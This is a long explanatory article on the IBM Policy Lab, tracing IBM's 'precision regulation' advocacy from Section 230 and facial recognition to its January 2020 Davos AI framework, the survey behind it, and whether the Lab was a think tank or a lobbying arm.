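# The IBM Policy Lab: its launch at Davos in January 2020 and its place inside IBM

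## IBM's government affairs office and the origins of the Lab, 2018 to 2019

The IBM Policy Lab is a forum inside IBM that writes recommendations on technology policy and promotes them to lawmakers and regulators. The engineering society ASME has described it as "an IBM internal think tank". The Lab began work in November 2019 with a paper on facial recognition, and IBM formally launched it at Davos in January 2020, together with a framework for regulating AI.

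IBM's executives and lobbyists developed the Lab's central idea, which IBM calls "precision regulation", in 2018 and 2019, before the Lab launched. It means rules aimed at particular uses of a technology, and at the firms that control those uses, instead of bans or broad rules on the technology as a whole. They first worked on the idea during a fight over social media that had little to do with AI.

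### Government and Regulatory Affairs

IBM's Government and Regulatory Affairs office (GRA) manages the company's dealings with governments worldwide, with staff in the Americas, Europe, Africa and Asia. It is an advocacy office, and IBM's *Positions and associations* web page openly gives its purpose as "supporting IBM's growth and business operations". IBM's published rules on lobbying require GRA's prior approval for anyone to lobby on the company's behalf. GRA also reports to the board from time to time on the company's policies and spending in this area. At least once a year, it brings the executives who represent IBM in the various US states to Washington for two days of briefings and meetings with members of Congress.

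Christopher Padilla ran the office for 15 years. He led a team of advocates in 36 countries and was responsible for IBM's compliance with trade rules and sanctions, according to *Christopher Padilla*, a profile by Brunswick Group, the advisory firm he later joined. He had earlier worked in government on export controls, which also come up in the Lab's first paper. In September 2006 the Senate confirmed him as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, the second-ranking official in the bureau that handles those controls (Gibson Dunn, 2006). He oversaw the rules on exports that the United States restricts for reasons of national security, nonproliferation or foreign policy, according to STM's biography *Christopher A. Padilla*. In December 2007 the Senate confirmed him as Under Secretary for International Trade, the head of an agency with more than 2,200 staff, according to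 the International Trade Administration's *Christopher A. Padilla*.

IBM does not give money, employees' time, goods or services to political parties or candidates in any country, even where the law allows it. It therefore has no political action committee, the kind of fund many American companies use to donate to candidates. Frank Cary, then IBM's chief executive, explained in 1978 that "our political actions center around issues, not candidates". The New York Times' *IBM Doesn't Donate to Politicians. Other Firms Should Take Note* quotes the line with approval.

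The rule still allows lobbying, on which IBM spends millions of dollars a year, according to the same article. IBM also lists thirteen trade associations that lobby in the US and receive at least $50,000 a year each from the company. Padilla's summary was that IBM engages "in policy, not politics". Because IBM cannot donate to candidates, it has more reason than most companies to publish policy arguments, which may help explain why it wanted something like the Lab.

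### From the "regulatory scalpel" to "reasonable care"

The social media fight was over Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law. Breakingviews, the Reuters commentary service, traces the law to two court cases about early online services. One court held that CompuServe was not liable for its users' posts because it did not moderate them, while another held Prodigy liable because it did. The rulings gave companies an incentive not to moderate. Congress removed that incentive by providing that an online service does not count as the publisher of other people's content, and by protecting services that take down offensive material.

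By March 2018 Padilla wanted to cut back the protection that Section 230 gave internet companies. In IBM's *With Great Technology Comes Great Responsibility* he backed SESTA, a bill that would let victims and law enforcement act against internet companies that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. He also supported disclosure rules for online political advertising and announced that IBM would oppose including similar immunity in the new North American trade agreement. He called the exceptions he wanted "sensibly crafted" and "limited". The same day, The Register's *We should pass laws to make Google's life hard!* (2018) accused IBM of self-interest, observing that IBM, like Oracle and HPE, was supporting laws that would burden the web companies that had been taking its business, but conceded that IBM had a point about the platforms avoiding responsibility.

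In November 2018, Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, spoke at an event in Brussels with senior EU officials. She blamed a "trust crisis" on the way "a few dominant consumer-facing platform companies" handled personal data, as Fortune's *A 'Trust Crisis'* (2018) reported. She asked governments to use "a regulatory scalpel, not a sledgehammer", to spare the "more responsible parts of the digital economy". She strongly implied that these included business-to-business markets, where IBM does most of its trade and where, she said, "the power dynamic is very different". She also wanted platforms that tolerate illegal content to lose their legal protection, which Axios' *IBM CEO argues web platforms should be liable for content* called one of the most aggressive options open to policymakers.

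The scalpel metaphor took a few months to become the term "precision regulation". In January 2019, IBM asked in a blog post from Davos for regulation "laser-focused on fixing the real problem" (IBM, 2019). In an undated interview with Brunswick Group, probably from 2019, IBM's Liam Benham used "precision regulation" alongside the scalpel metaphor and repeated Rometty's sentence about platforms and illegal content almost word for word. On 10 July 2019 (the date comes from a footnote in Armijo (2023)), Ryan Hagemann, a technology policy executive in GRA, used the term in the title of a post and tied it to a legal proposal.

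Hagemann defined precision regulation as laws "tailored to hold companies more accountable, without becoming over-broad or hindering innovation". In the post on IBM's policy blog, he applied this to Section 230. Platforms then had immunity by default, even if they did nothing about illegal material. Under his proposal, they would keep it only if they took "reasonable care" to prevent unlawful uses of their services, for instance by quickly deleting child pornography or posts that promote mass violence, suicide or the sale of illegal drugs. The protection for companies that voluntarily remove material would not change. Hagemann credited the reasonable-care standard to a 2017 paper by Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes.

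The duty would bind a company only if it hosted information, made it available to the public, and had the technical means, the practical ability and the right to moderate it. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter met all of those conditions. A firm that stores a bank's records or rents out servers does not itself make anything public, and often has no right to go through its client's files. Hagemann wrote that responsibility should not reach "every entity that may be remotely connected" to building or running the internet, and much of IBM's own business had roughly that kind of remote connection.

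The charge of self-interest has a good deal of truth in it. Nix (2019), in *IBM Joins Call to Trim Liability Shield*, reported that the plan would fall largely on social media and change less for older technology companies such as IBM. Breakingviews suggested a more defensive motive. Members of Congress were attacking Section 230 from several directions, and Senator Josh Hawley had a bill that would make the largest platforms prove their political neutrality to keep their immunity. A wholesale rewrite might have made web hosts and data storage firms liable too. On that reading, IBM was offering Congress a narrow change to prevent a broader one, a motive that is still self-interested but less predatory than the one The Register had in mind.

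The harshest critic was the technology blog Techdirt, whose *IBM's Ridiculous Opportunism* accused IBM of giving up a protection it hardly needed in order to handicap rivals and create a market for content filters, perhaps built on its Watson AI system. The article offers no evidence for the claim about filters, but its legal objection is much stronger. Section 230 lets a platform get a lawsuit thrown out early, whereas a platform relying on reasonable care would have to prove that care in court, at considerable expense. Platforms unsure of winning would then delete lawful posts to be safe. Hagemann answered that the standard is flexible enough to suit different business models, but courts would have to spend years settling what such a flexible standard requires.

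By the autumn of 2019 Rometty was also using the new term, though on a different subject. At a conference held by the software company Box, she called herself "such a strong advocate on precision regulation", according to Verdict. She wanted a single American privacy law for consumers, and complained that legislators failed to distinguish consumer data from business data and so risked stopping companies from moving their own data across borders. Here too, "precision" meant that the rules would not cover IBM's main market.

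### The facial recognition paper

The Lab's first paper shifted the argument to a technology that IBM did sell. Hagemann wrote it with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and a news agency report in Dawn (2019) dates its release to Tuesday 5 November. Hagemann, who had signed as a GRA executive in July, signed this paper as co-director of the IBM Policy Lab, which a note at the foot of the paper introduced as "a new forum". There was no ceremony, and VentureBeat later wrote that the Lab had "soft-launched" that month.

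San Francisco and other cities had by then moved to ban facial recognition by government bodies. In IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, Montgomery and Hagemann replied that the term covers several technologies with different risks. Face detection only distinguishes a face from other objects in an image, so a city can use it to count people in a street without identifying them. Facial matching searches for a face in a database of many, which is how police look for a suspect in a crowd. They placed facial authentication between the two, because it compares a face with a single stored profile, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. They wrote that "it simply does not make sense" to regulate a smartphone and a police body camera alike.

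They made three proposals:

- Notice and consent. Organisations would generally need a person's consent before using facial recognition to authenticate their identity. A social network that scans uploaded photos for a user's face would need that user to opt in. A shop sign that guesses age, gender or expression would need only a clear notice, so that people could walk away.
- Export controls. The Commerce Department keeps a list of products with both civilian and military uses, and restricts their sale according to where they are going and what the buyer will do with them. The list already covered fingerprint and voice scanners, and Montgomery and Hagemann wanted facial recognition added, especially products that match one face against many.
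- Police disclosure. The Department of Justice or state attorneys general would require regular public reports on how police use the technology. Police would also need a human to check its results at appropriate points in an investigation.

The export proposal concerned the rules that Padilla had overseen at Commerce, and his office at IBM would have had to ensure that the company complied. It is the clearest case of IBM asking for a restriction on what it could sell. The other two proposals would have placed most of the obligations on IBM's customers. Montgomery and Hagemann wrote that whoever deploys the system should be responsible for obtaining consent, and the disclosure rules would have bound police forces. Montgomery and Hagemann also declared mass surveillance and racial profiling "off-limits", but none of the three proposals would have outlawed either inside the United States.

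That omission matters because of IBM's record. Type Investigations (2018) found, from internal documents and interviews, that IBM had used New York police camera footage to develop software that searches video for people by hair colour, facial hair and skin tone. A version IBM released in 2017 could tag people as "Asian", "Black" or "White". The New York police say they declined the skin tone and ethnicity features, but a former IBM researcher on the project replied that the company would not have built them without the department's interest. The software does not establish who anyone is, so in the paper's scheme it fits best under detection rather than authentication or matching. Detection sounds like the most harmless of the three categories, but a search by skin tone could obviously be used for the racial profiling the paper condemns.

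IBM had already relied on the same distinction to defend its sales. In May 2019 BuzzFeed News reported that an IBM representative at a conference in Dubai hoped to sell the company's video analysis software to police and security services in the United Arab Emirates. A spokesperson answered that the product could not recognise individual faces and only labelled "objects" in a video. The November paper exposed IBM to more regulation than the Section 230 post had, but it proposed limits the company could accept. IBM abandoned facial recognition altogether seven months later, as Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*.

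Montgomery's case for rules over bans rested on trust and on lost benefits. "Absent the trust, you're going to see calls for bans," she told Axios. *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans*, the article that quoted her, cited a poll in which support for the technology had dropped in a year from nearly half of Americans to two-fifths. The paper adds that a ban could deny travellers a quicker passage through the airport, or slow rescuers trying to identify disaster victims. Cities were trying to keep the technology out, and Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California said the proposal would "clear the way for the deployment of this authoritarian technology" against the wishes of the public and of elected legislatures.

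The two sides were further apart than the phrase "blanket bans" suggests. San Francisco's ban applied to government, not to people unlocking their phones with their faces. Montgomery and Hagemann had themselves written that regulators should look at the use and the end user, and by that test a rule against police use is already fairly precise. The two sides still disagreed about whether public reports and human checks could make face matching by police acceptable. The paper's only example of precise regulation applied to police was a British proposal. The Information Commissioner had called for a binding code on live facial recognition, but no police force had yet worked under one.

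## The Davos launch and the call for precision regulation of AI, January 2020

On 21 January 2020, eleven weeks after the facial recognition paper, the Lab extended its argument to AI as a whole in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a three-page paper by its co-directors, Hagemann in Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels. VentureBeat reported that IBM formally announced the Lab the same day. Ginni Rometty hosted a panel discussion in Davos the next day.

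In its press release, IBM counts the Wednesday event as the formal launch. CIO Dive reports that Rometty spoke and announced the Lab on Tuesday, but it probably confused the two days. *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020), a Bloomberg report published before the panel, also puts the event on Wednesday.

### The panel

IBM held the discussion alongside the World Economic Forum's annual meeting and called it "Walking the Tech Tightrope: How to Balance Trust with Innovation". Rometty's guests were Joe Kaeser, the chief executive of Siemens, Chris Liddell, the White House deputy chief of staff for policy coordination, and Ángel Gurría, the secretary-general of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Julia Chatterley of CNN International moderated. IBM listed no speakers from the European Commission or civil liberties groups.

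CIO Dive paraphrases Rometty as saying that companies building AI must make it transparent, check it for bias and consider what values it represents. The detailed proposals came from Hagemann and Leclerc. Padilla, whose office employed them both, said in the press release that there was "an abundance of technology but a shortage of actionable policy ideas".

### Washington, Brussels and Google

On 7 January 2020 the White House published draft guidance on AI for federal agencies. Axios' *White House pushes light-touch regulation for AI* (2020) described it partly as a signal to companies that the administration was wary of expansive rules. The draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), supports that reading. It told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", to consider new regulation only after deciding it was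 necessary, and to prefer voluntary consensus standards, which are technical standards that companies and other interested parties agree among themselves. The Office of Management and Budget's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) invited comments until 13 March.

Ursula von der Leyen, the new president of the European Commission, had promised a legislative approach to AI within 100 days of taking office on 1 December 2019. (IBM's press release wrongly gives this as the first 100 days of 2020.) Drozdiak (2020), in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, described a leaked draft of the Commission's planned white paper, with binding requirements for "high-risk sectors" such as health care and transport. The draft also discussed banning facial recognition in public spaces for several years, though officials did not recommend it. By 21 January, the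 day the Lab published its paper, a new draft had dropped the ban, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. The paper therefore came too late to influence that decision.

Other companies were also asking for rules. *A.I. needs to be regulated* (Drozdiak, 2020) reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, told an audience in Brussels on 20 January that he had "no question" that AI needed regulation. He added that existing laws, such as Europe's privacy regulation, would often be enough as a starting point. At Davos, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the world should not wait for the technology to mature before regulating it. The Washington Post's *Google's Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020) called support for regulation the hottest trend among Silicon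 Valley executives, "as long as the rules are written on their terms."

The Post was writing about Pichai and his industry, and IBM was already involved in AI policy in both capitals. Brody and Carville reported that the company had worked with the Trump administration on AI regulation since the previous summer. It had also advised a European expert group that recommended against unnecessarily prescriptive rules. The Lab's paper resembles the White House draft in several places. IBM may have been partly responsible, though the draft could equally have influenced the paper.

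### The framework

Hagemann and Leclerc wrote that it was "past time to move from principles to policy". Their framework has three pillars:

- Accountability, in proportion to the risk of the application and to the company's part in it.
- Transparency about where a system is in use, how it is used and why it reaches its results.
- Fairness and security, which companies check by testing for bias before deployment and again during use.

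"Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence" divides companies into providers and owners to decide who is accountable for what. A provider contributes research, tools or programming interfaces to an AI system. An owner trains, controls, operates or owns the model that goes into commercial use. One company can be both. Under the paper's proposal, responsibility should go to whichever of the two has better control over the possible harm.

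Hagemann and Leclerc cite the OECD's AI principles in support of this split, but the sentence they quote is only about governments supporting "an agile transition" from research to deployment and does not mention accountability. The split suits a company like IBM, which sells AI to other businesses. IBM would often be the provider and its client the owner, although IBM would also count as an owner wherever it trained or ran the model itself.

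The level of risk depends on how much harm the intended use could do, how automated the system is, and how heavily its user relies on it. The duties grow with the risk, an approach known as risk-based regulation. This changed what IBM meant by "precision". The AI framework covers every provider and owner, including IBM, whereas the Section 230 proposal had left out most of IBM's own business. The framework is precise only in that riskier uses carry more duties.

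IBM's paper makes five demands of these companies:

1. Appoint a lead official for AI ethics. This person answers for the company's internal rules and for bodies such as an ethics board, which oversee risk assessments and plans to reduce harm.
2. Assess the risk. Every provider and owner makes a quick first assessment. Higher-risk uses need a detailed one, which the company documents, keeps for a minimum period and leaves open to audit.
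3. Disclose the AI. Companies make the purpose of a system clear to consumers and businesses, but need not reveal source code or trade secrets. Low-risk systems may not need the same disclosure.
4. Explain its results. A system whose decisions or recommendations could seriously affect someone should be able to give reasons for them. Companies keep records of its input and training data, and provide documentation on matters such as its confidence and its errors.
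5. Test for bias. Providers and owners test for fairness, bias, robustness and security, both before sale or deployment and afterwards, and fix what they find. Owners also have to make sure that their use of the system complies with anti-discrimination law and other statutes.

An invented example, not from the paper, illustrates how this would work. Suppose a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain trains it on records of its past hires. The software firm is the provider and the supermarket is the owner. A bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job. If recruiters open only the top twenty applications, they rely on the tool heavily, and it in effect rejects everyone else without human review. The risk is therefore high on every count. The software firm would have to test the tool for bias before selling it. The supermarket would have to assess the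 risk in detail, disclose the tool's purpose, keep records of the training data, and keep checking whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men.

The rejected applicant's position is less clear, because Hagemann and Leclerc want documentation that "the relevant end-user can understand", and the end user of a hiring tool is arguably the recruiter. They do not say whether an applicant could demand an explanation.

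When a spam filter misfiles a message, the harm is small because the message usually sits in the junk folder until someone finds it. The filter's maker could do only a cursory assessment and perhaps disclose nothing. But the filter runs without human involvement and most people rely on it completely, so it scores high on two of the three factors. Any sensible assessor would let the small harm outweigh both. Still, Hagemann and Leclerc give no weights for the factors and no threshold between low and high risk, and that omission would matter a good deal in harder cases.

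The companies that make or run the system also do the scoring, and they have an obvious reason to score low. By contrast, under the Commission's draft of 21 January, as Agence Europe described it, an application would count as high-risk if it belonged to a listed sector (health, transport, police or law) and its particular use was also risky. Independent auditors and test centres would then examine the algorithm and its data in advance. Under the Lab's framework, the supermarket could classify, assess and test its own hiring tool, and nobody outside would necessarily look at the results.

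### Standards, safe harbours and spot checks

Hagemann and Leclerc write that governments can encourage good bias testing, seemingly the toughest of the five demands, without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Companies would instead follow agreed definitions, best practices and global standards.

Under this plan, governments would ask existing bodies to bring interested parties together and speed up work on standards. The paper's examples are CENELEC, which sets European electrotechnical standards, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. Governments would also help finance testbeds, where companies, academics and affected communities could work out together how to measure things like accuracy and fairness. Finally, they would give companies reasons to adopt the standards voluntarily.

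Much would then depend on the content of the standards. Brody and Carville gave the example of housing, where an algorithm that uses postcodes or past mortgage rates can carry old discrimination against African Americans into new decisions. Whoever wrote a standard would have to decide how to measure that effect and how much of it to allow. Route Fifty's *IBM calls for AI standards, regulation* (2020), which presented the paper mainly as a call for standards, quoted the data scientist Cheryl Martin as saying that the word bias "means different things to different people". Companies such as IBM would help write the standards and so help choose among those meanings.

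Companies that adopted a standard could receive a liability safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal claims if it has taken specified steps. This would have given AI companies, including IBM, a new protection. Hagemann's reasonable-care proposal had set similar terms for social media platforms, but they would have had to meet conditions to keep a protection they already had.

The safe harbour is hard to reconcile with the paper's promise on discrimination. Hagemann and Leclerc insist that whatever anti-discrimination law forbids should stay forbidden when an automated system is involved. Suppose the supermarket's tool meets every recognised standard and still turns away qualified women. Either the women can sue as before, and the safe harbour gives the supermarket little protection, or they cannot, and the law has become weaker for automated decisions. The paper mentions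 "various levels" of protection, which may allow a compromise, but it does not describe one.

It also names no regulator and no penalties. Some of the five demands read like legal duties, especially disclosure, which Hagemann and Leclerc want to require by default. Others read more like good practice. For instance, Hagemann and Leclerc hope for "a market environment that prioritizes the adoption of lead AI ethics officials", which falls short of a law requiring companies to appoint them.

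IBM went further in its press release, writing that for higher-risk uses, "co-regulation" should reinforce bias testing, with companies doing the tests and government carrying out "spot checks for compliance". The PDF version of the paper doesn't mention spot checks, and uses "co-regulatory" only for the bodies that would develop standards. It also lacks the release's statement that nobody should be "tricked into interacting with AI".

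IBM issued the paper in more than one version. The excerpts in *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2020) differ from the PDF in the passage on the OECD, so another version may have included the spot checks. Or the press release may have proposed more than the paper did. The difference is important because spot checks are the only measure in either document that would have a public official check a company's testing. Even spot checks would cover only higher-risk uses, and under the Lab's framework the company itself first judges which uses those are.

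### The Morning Consult survey

IBM backed the proposals with a survey it had commissioned from the polling firm Morning Consult. In the headline result, 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred "precision regulation" of technology, while fewer than 10% in either region preferred "broad regulation". The paper and the press release both give these figures without the wording of the question.

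The wording is in Morning Consult's *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020). The firm questioned 3,259 adults online between 8 and 13 January, in the United States and in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. The margins of error were 3 points for the American figures and 2 for the European ones, which implies roughly a thousand Americans and twice as many Europeans. That is a respectable sample, and the problem lies in the question. Respondents chose between two descriptions:

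- Precision regulation "carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology".
- Broad regulation "bans the use of the entire technology".

The only other answer was "don't know" or "not sure", which 31% of Americans and 21% of Europeans chose.

Hardly anyone wants to ban an entire technology, and the question does not specify which technology. Someone who wanted government licences for every hiring algorithm would have had to choose precision regulation, and so would someone who wanted almost no rules. The Commission's plan for binding requirements on high-risk uses would also count as "precision" by this definition. The figures show that very few people favoured outright bans, which is some evidence against the bans that IBM opposed. They cannot show that the public preferred IBM's version of regulation to a stricter one, because the only stricter option in the survey was a ban.

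Morning Consult's questions about the individual demands are more useful, since they describe something definite. Support was consistently lower in the United States:

| Proposal | US | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the technology's potential for harm | 65% | 74% |
| Explain how and why the system makes its decisions | 66% | 75% |
| Test for fairness, bias, robustness and security | 65% | 74% |
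| Report that an AI system is being used for decisions | 63% | 74% |
| Appoint an official responsible for trustworthy AI | 57% | 70% |

These are solid majorities for measures that most respondents had probably never thought about. The ethics official, the first measure in the Lab's paper, was the least popular. The survey had no questions about government inspections, fines or independent audits, so it doesn't show whether respondents thought the Lab's list was enough.

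In a result that IBM left out of its press release, only 43% of respondents trusted technology companies to use facial recognition responsibly, against 59% for law enforcement agencies. The question covered only one technology, but the result suggests that respondents might not have trusted companies to assess themselves, as IBM's framework relies on them to do.

Morning Consult also found slightly more people comfortable with facial matching (55%) than with simple face detection (51%), although the Lab's earlier paper had treated matching as the kind of facial recognition most in need of control. The survey's examples may explain the difference, since it illustrated matching with police looking for a suspect and detection with estimates of crowd sizes or traffic.

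### IBM's reasons for moving early

Padilla told Brody and Carville that if companies refused all regulation or waited, "the chances are higher that governments will react to something that happens", and the result would be "more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation". One example of such an event was the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained the personal data of millions of Americans from Facebook without their knowledge. AI had not yet had a similar scandal, and Padilla thought there was still time to act before one occurred. He also said that complying with standards could become a selling point and might lower companies' legal liability.

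Brody and Carville also noted that IBM had staked its future on AI and cloud services without yet showing significant revenue growth from either, and that its sales had fallen for five quarters in a row. Leading the debate on regulation gave the company a chance to look like a technology leader again. CIO Dive was more favorable, saying the framework could be influential if developers came to see it as a safe set of common principles.

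Brody and Carville thought IBM wanted rules stricter than industry might write alone, but milder than governments might impose. Their view fits Europe well, where the Commission was considering compulsory outside checks before high-risk systems could go into use, while the Lab proposed self-assessment, standards and, at most, spot checks.

It fits Washington less well, because the government there was itself urging restraint. Vought asked agencies to consider whether existing disclosure rules were sufficient before adding any, while Hagemann and Leclerc wanted disclosure to be the default for many companies, so IBM was asking for more regulation on this point than the White House wanted. IBM and the White House were much closer on standards. In his draft, Vought also preferred voluntary standards, encouraged agencies to consider relying on private-sector compliance checks, and suggested pilot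 programmes with safe harbours for particular AI applications.

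## Who ran the Lab and how it fitted into IBM

Two men signed the AI paper. Hagemann had come to IBM from think tanks and Leclerc from trade associations. Both held jobs in GRA, the office that represents IBM to governments, while they directed the Lab and wrote its papers.

### The co-directors

Hagemann had been a senior fellow and director of technology policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, where he wrote about subjects including driverless cars, commercial drones and genetic modification. In May 2019 he joined the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, as a senior policy fellow, according to ICLE's *Ryan Hagemann*. He can only have stayed about two months, since he was signing posts as an IBM executive by 10 July. VentureBeat mistakenly placed ICLE "at the Niskanen Center", though the two are separate organisations.

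Hagemann specialized in "soft law". In the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About "Soft Law"*, he followed the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Braden Allenby in defining it as arrangements that "create substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable". These include guidance documents, voluntary standards, policy statements and codes of best practice. Typically, a federal agency invites companies, academics and civil society groups to a series of meetings, they try to agree on a set of practices, and the result is published as guidance. His main example was the Department of Transportation's guidelines on self-driving cars, which were developing faster than legislators could write rules for them.

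Hagemann argued that regulators know about the problems of existing industries but have little information about new ones. He said informal rules, or soft law, let them adapt without burdening entrepreneurs too much. He acknowledged that conservatives thought soft law gave agencies too much deference, and that progressives thought it did too little to restrain self-regulation. He replied to the progressives that agencies would remain a backstop against "egregious excesses". That only works if an agency is willing to return to binding rules when companies ignore the informal ones.

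Hagemann, Skees and Thierer argued in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* that soft law was already the dominant way of governing new technology in the United States, and predicted that "for better or worse" it would become the norm in many industries.

Much of this reappears in the Lab's AI paper, whose plan for voluntary standards on bias testing is soft law much as Hagemann had described it. But the paper's safe harbour from liability would have needed binding law, because without it a company could not rely on the safe harbour in court.

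Leclerc had spent his career in Brussels. He managed a music industry association there from 2006 to 2013, then became a policy director at Digitaleurope, a technology trade association. He joined GRA in 2015. According to *Jean-Marc Leclerc*, a speaker profile from the Washington think tank ITIF, his early work at GRA covered intellectual property, blockchain and the Digital Single Market, the EU's programme for removing barriers to online trade between its members. By January 2020 he led GRA's EU Affairs team. RegHorizon's speaker profile, also titled *Jean-Marc Leclerc*, describes his job as coordinating IBM's engagement on EU policy.

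Leclerc also held posts in two trade associations at the time of the launch. He chaired the Europe, Middle East and Africa policy committee of BSA, which represents software companies. At the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU), he helped lead the committee on the digital economy as one of its vice-chairs. A Commission official might therefore have met him as IBM's head of EU affairs, as co-director of the Lab, or as the chairman of an industry committee.

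### Washington and Brussels

Hagemann worked in Washington and Leclerc in Brussels, and the byline of their AI paper lists both cities. Together they wrote a bi-weekly newsletter, which IBM advertised as covering technology policy "from AI to quantum to 5G". Hagemann wrote the facial recognition paper with Montgomery rather than Leclerc, and most of its proposals were for American agencies.

According to IBM's press release, the Lab had also published on climate change, "technological sovereignty" and principles for Europe's digital future by the time of the launch. Technological sovereignty is the idea that a country or region should control the technology it depends on. In Europe that often means relying less on American suppliers, so IBM, as one of those suppliers, had reason to worry about it.

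IBM has not explained why it gave the Lab two directors, but the reason was probably commercial. If IBM sells the same credit-scoring software to banks in Chicago and Frankfurt, and American and European regulators define bias differently, it may have to test the software twice and keep two sets of documents. Hagemann and Leclerc asked for globally recognised standards, and GRA describes its aims as "global consistency and local relevancy". With a director in each capital, IBM could pursue both aims by making the same argument everywhere and tying it to local institutions, as the AI paper does when it proposes CENELEC for Europe and NIST for the United States.

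The arrangement was also useful because the European Commission was drafting binding requirements while the White House was telling agencies to hold back on regulation. IBM needed someone in Brussels who could follow a law through its drafts, and a forum run only from Washington would probably have looked like an American company lecturing Europeans.

### The Lab and GRA

The best evidence for the double roles is in the biographies at the end of IBM's AI paper. They list Hagemann as the Lab's co-director and a "Technology Policy Executive" in GRA, and Leclerc as the leader of GRA's EU team. A later speaker profile, BBB National Programs' *Ryan Hagemann*, still gives Hagemann both an IBM policy job and the Lab title. Joshua New, a senior fellow of the Lab, was also an IBM technology policy executive, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joshua New*, and had previously worked at ITIF's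 Center for Data Innovation.

Hagemann and New were also lobbyists in the legal sense. American companies must regularly disclose what they lobby on and who does it. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2021), which Padilla signed on 20 January 2021, covers the last quarter of 2020 and lists both men among eight lobbyists on technology policy. That heading included "AI regulatory governance", facial recognition and reform of Section 230, which were the subjects of the AI paper, the facial recognition paper and Hagemann's July 2019 post respectively. The eight lobbied both houses of Congress and several agencies, including NIST, which the Lab wanted to develop AI standards, and the Office of Management and Budget, which had issued the White House's draft guidance.

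The form lists lobbyists by broad subject, so it doesn't show whether Hagemann himself spoke to NIST, or what he said. It also doesn't prove that he was already lobbying by Davos, though his GRA post makes that likely.

Padilla was the Lab's main spokesman at its launch. He made the only statement about it in the press release, promising that it would "set a new standard for how business can partner with governments", and he presented the AI proposals to Brody and Carville. The idea for the Lab may have come from IBM's communications staff. Ragan's *Adam Pratt*, a profile on the website of a company that serves the public relations industry, says that Pratt, IBM's director of issues and policy communications, "led the conceptualization and launch" of the Lab, which it calls a "thought leadership initiative". Such profiles usually flatter their subjects, and Pratt may have contributed more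 to the name and the event than to the policy ideas. Still, his job was to run communications for IBM's "global advocacy agenda", and IBM evidently treated the Lab as part of that work.

The Lab therefore very likely belonged to GRA and answered to Padilla, but this is an inference, because IBM has published no organisation chart showing the Lab under GRA. Its policy website presents the two side by side. There is no public budget or full staff list for the Lab, and no sign that it was a separate legal entity. The launch release is inconsistent about who paid for the Morning Consult survey, describing it as "sponsored by IBM" in one paragraph and "commissioned by the IBM Policy Lab" in another. The simplest explanation is that the Lab was a name for some of GRA's work and spent IBM's money.

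IBM's EU lobbying disclosures do not list the Lab separately either. For 2020 the company declared ten lobbyists, equivalent to 6.75 full-time posts, and lobbying costs of €1.75 million to €2 million, according to LobbyFacts' *IBM Corporation (IBM)*, which republishes data from the EU's register of lobbyists. LobbyFacts warns that both figures are unusually high and that IBM may have overstated them. The entry lists AI among the subjects IBM followed but does not mention the Lab or show how much of the money or staff time went into it.

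### Think tank or lobby

In a mission statement printed after the AI paper, IBM said the Lab would develop policy positions, consult outside experts and publish studies to guide lawmakers and business leaders. IBM complained that "some traffic in grandiose policy recommendations" and promised ideas that policymakers could "implement on day one".

The facial recognition paper came closest to fulfilling that promise, at least on exports, because the Commerce Department could have added a product to its existing control list without creating a new institution. The AI paper fell much further short, because lawmakers would first have had to fill its gaps on regulators, penalties and risk thresholds, and then wait for standards that did not yet exist.

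Reporters generally called the Lab a think tank. VentureBeat and PYMNTS's *IBM Announces Policy Lab To Help Ensure 'Trustworthy' Tech* both used the term, while CIO Dive more precisely called it "a new think tank within the company". By July 2020 IBM itself was calling the Lab "IBM's internal policy think tank".

The label fits some of the Lab's activities, since the Lab published papers and a survey and brought outsiders together. In July 2020, for example, it held an online discussion of technology and the pandemic, moderated by Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution. Montgomery spoke alongside Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee for consumer protection, and Lucrezia Busa, who handled AI and data protection in the office of the EU's justice commissioner. The guests knew the subject well, but they were also the kind of people IBM's lobbyists would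 want to meet. McMorris Rodgers used the event to call for a federal privacy law, which Rometty had asked for the year before.

The label fits much less well if it implies independence. Hagemann and Leclerc wrote in the company's voice, using phrases like "IBM has long argued". IBM's rules also require GRA and company lawyers to approve in advance any public policy advocacy that involves spending money or using employees. The Lab's papers probably fell under that rule, and if so, the Lab could publish only what GRA allowed.

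There is a strong case for calling this lobbying. IBM employed the authors to influence governments, they wrote about bills and rules that IBM was lobbying on, and lobbyists can leave a paper with survey figures behind after a meeting. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act defines lobbying more narrowly. Under the Act, publishing an article is not itself a lobbying contact, but research counts as lobbying activity if its author intends it for use in such contacts. Whether the AI paper counted would depend on whether Hagemann intended it for that use.

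In the Lab's defense, it published its arguments where anyone could attack them. The Lab carried IBM's name, its authors signed their work, and their biographies disclosed their GRA jobs. Critics can't respond to what is said in a private meeting with a regulator, and a trade association's position can hide which member wanted it. Hagemann had also argued for voluntary standards and flexible rules before he joined IBM, so he didn't simply adopt the company's opinions, although his views were presumably one reason IBM hired him.

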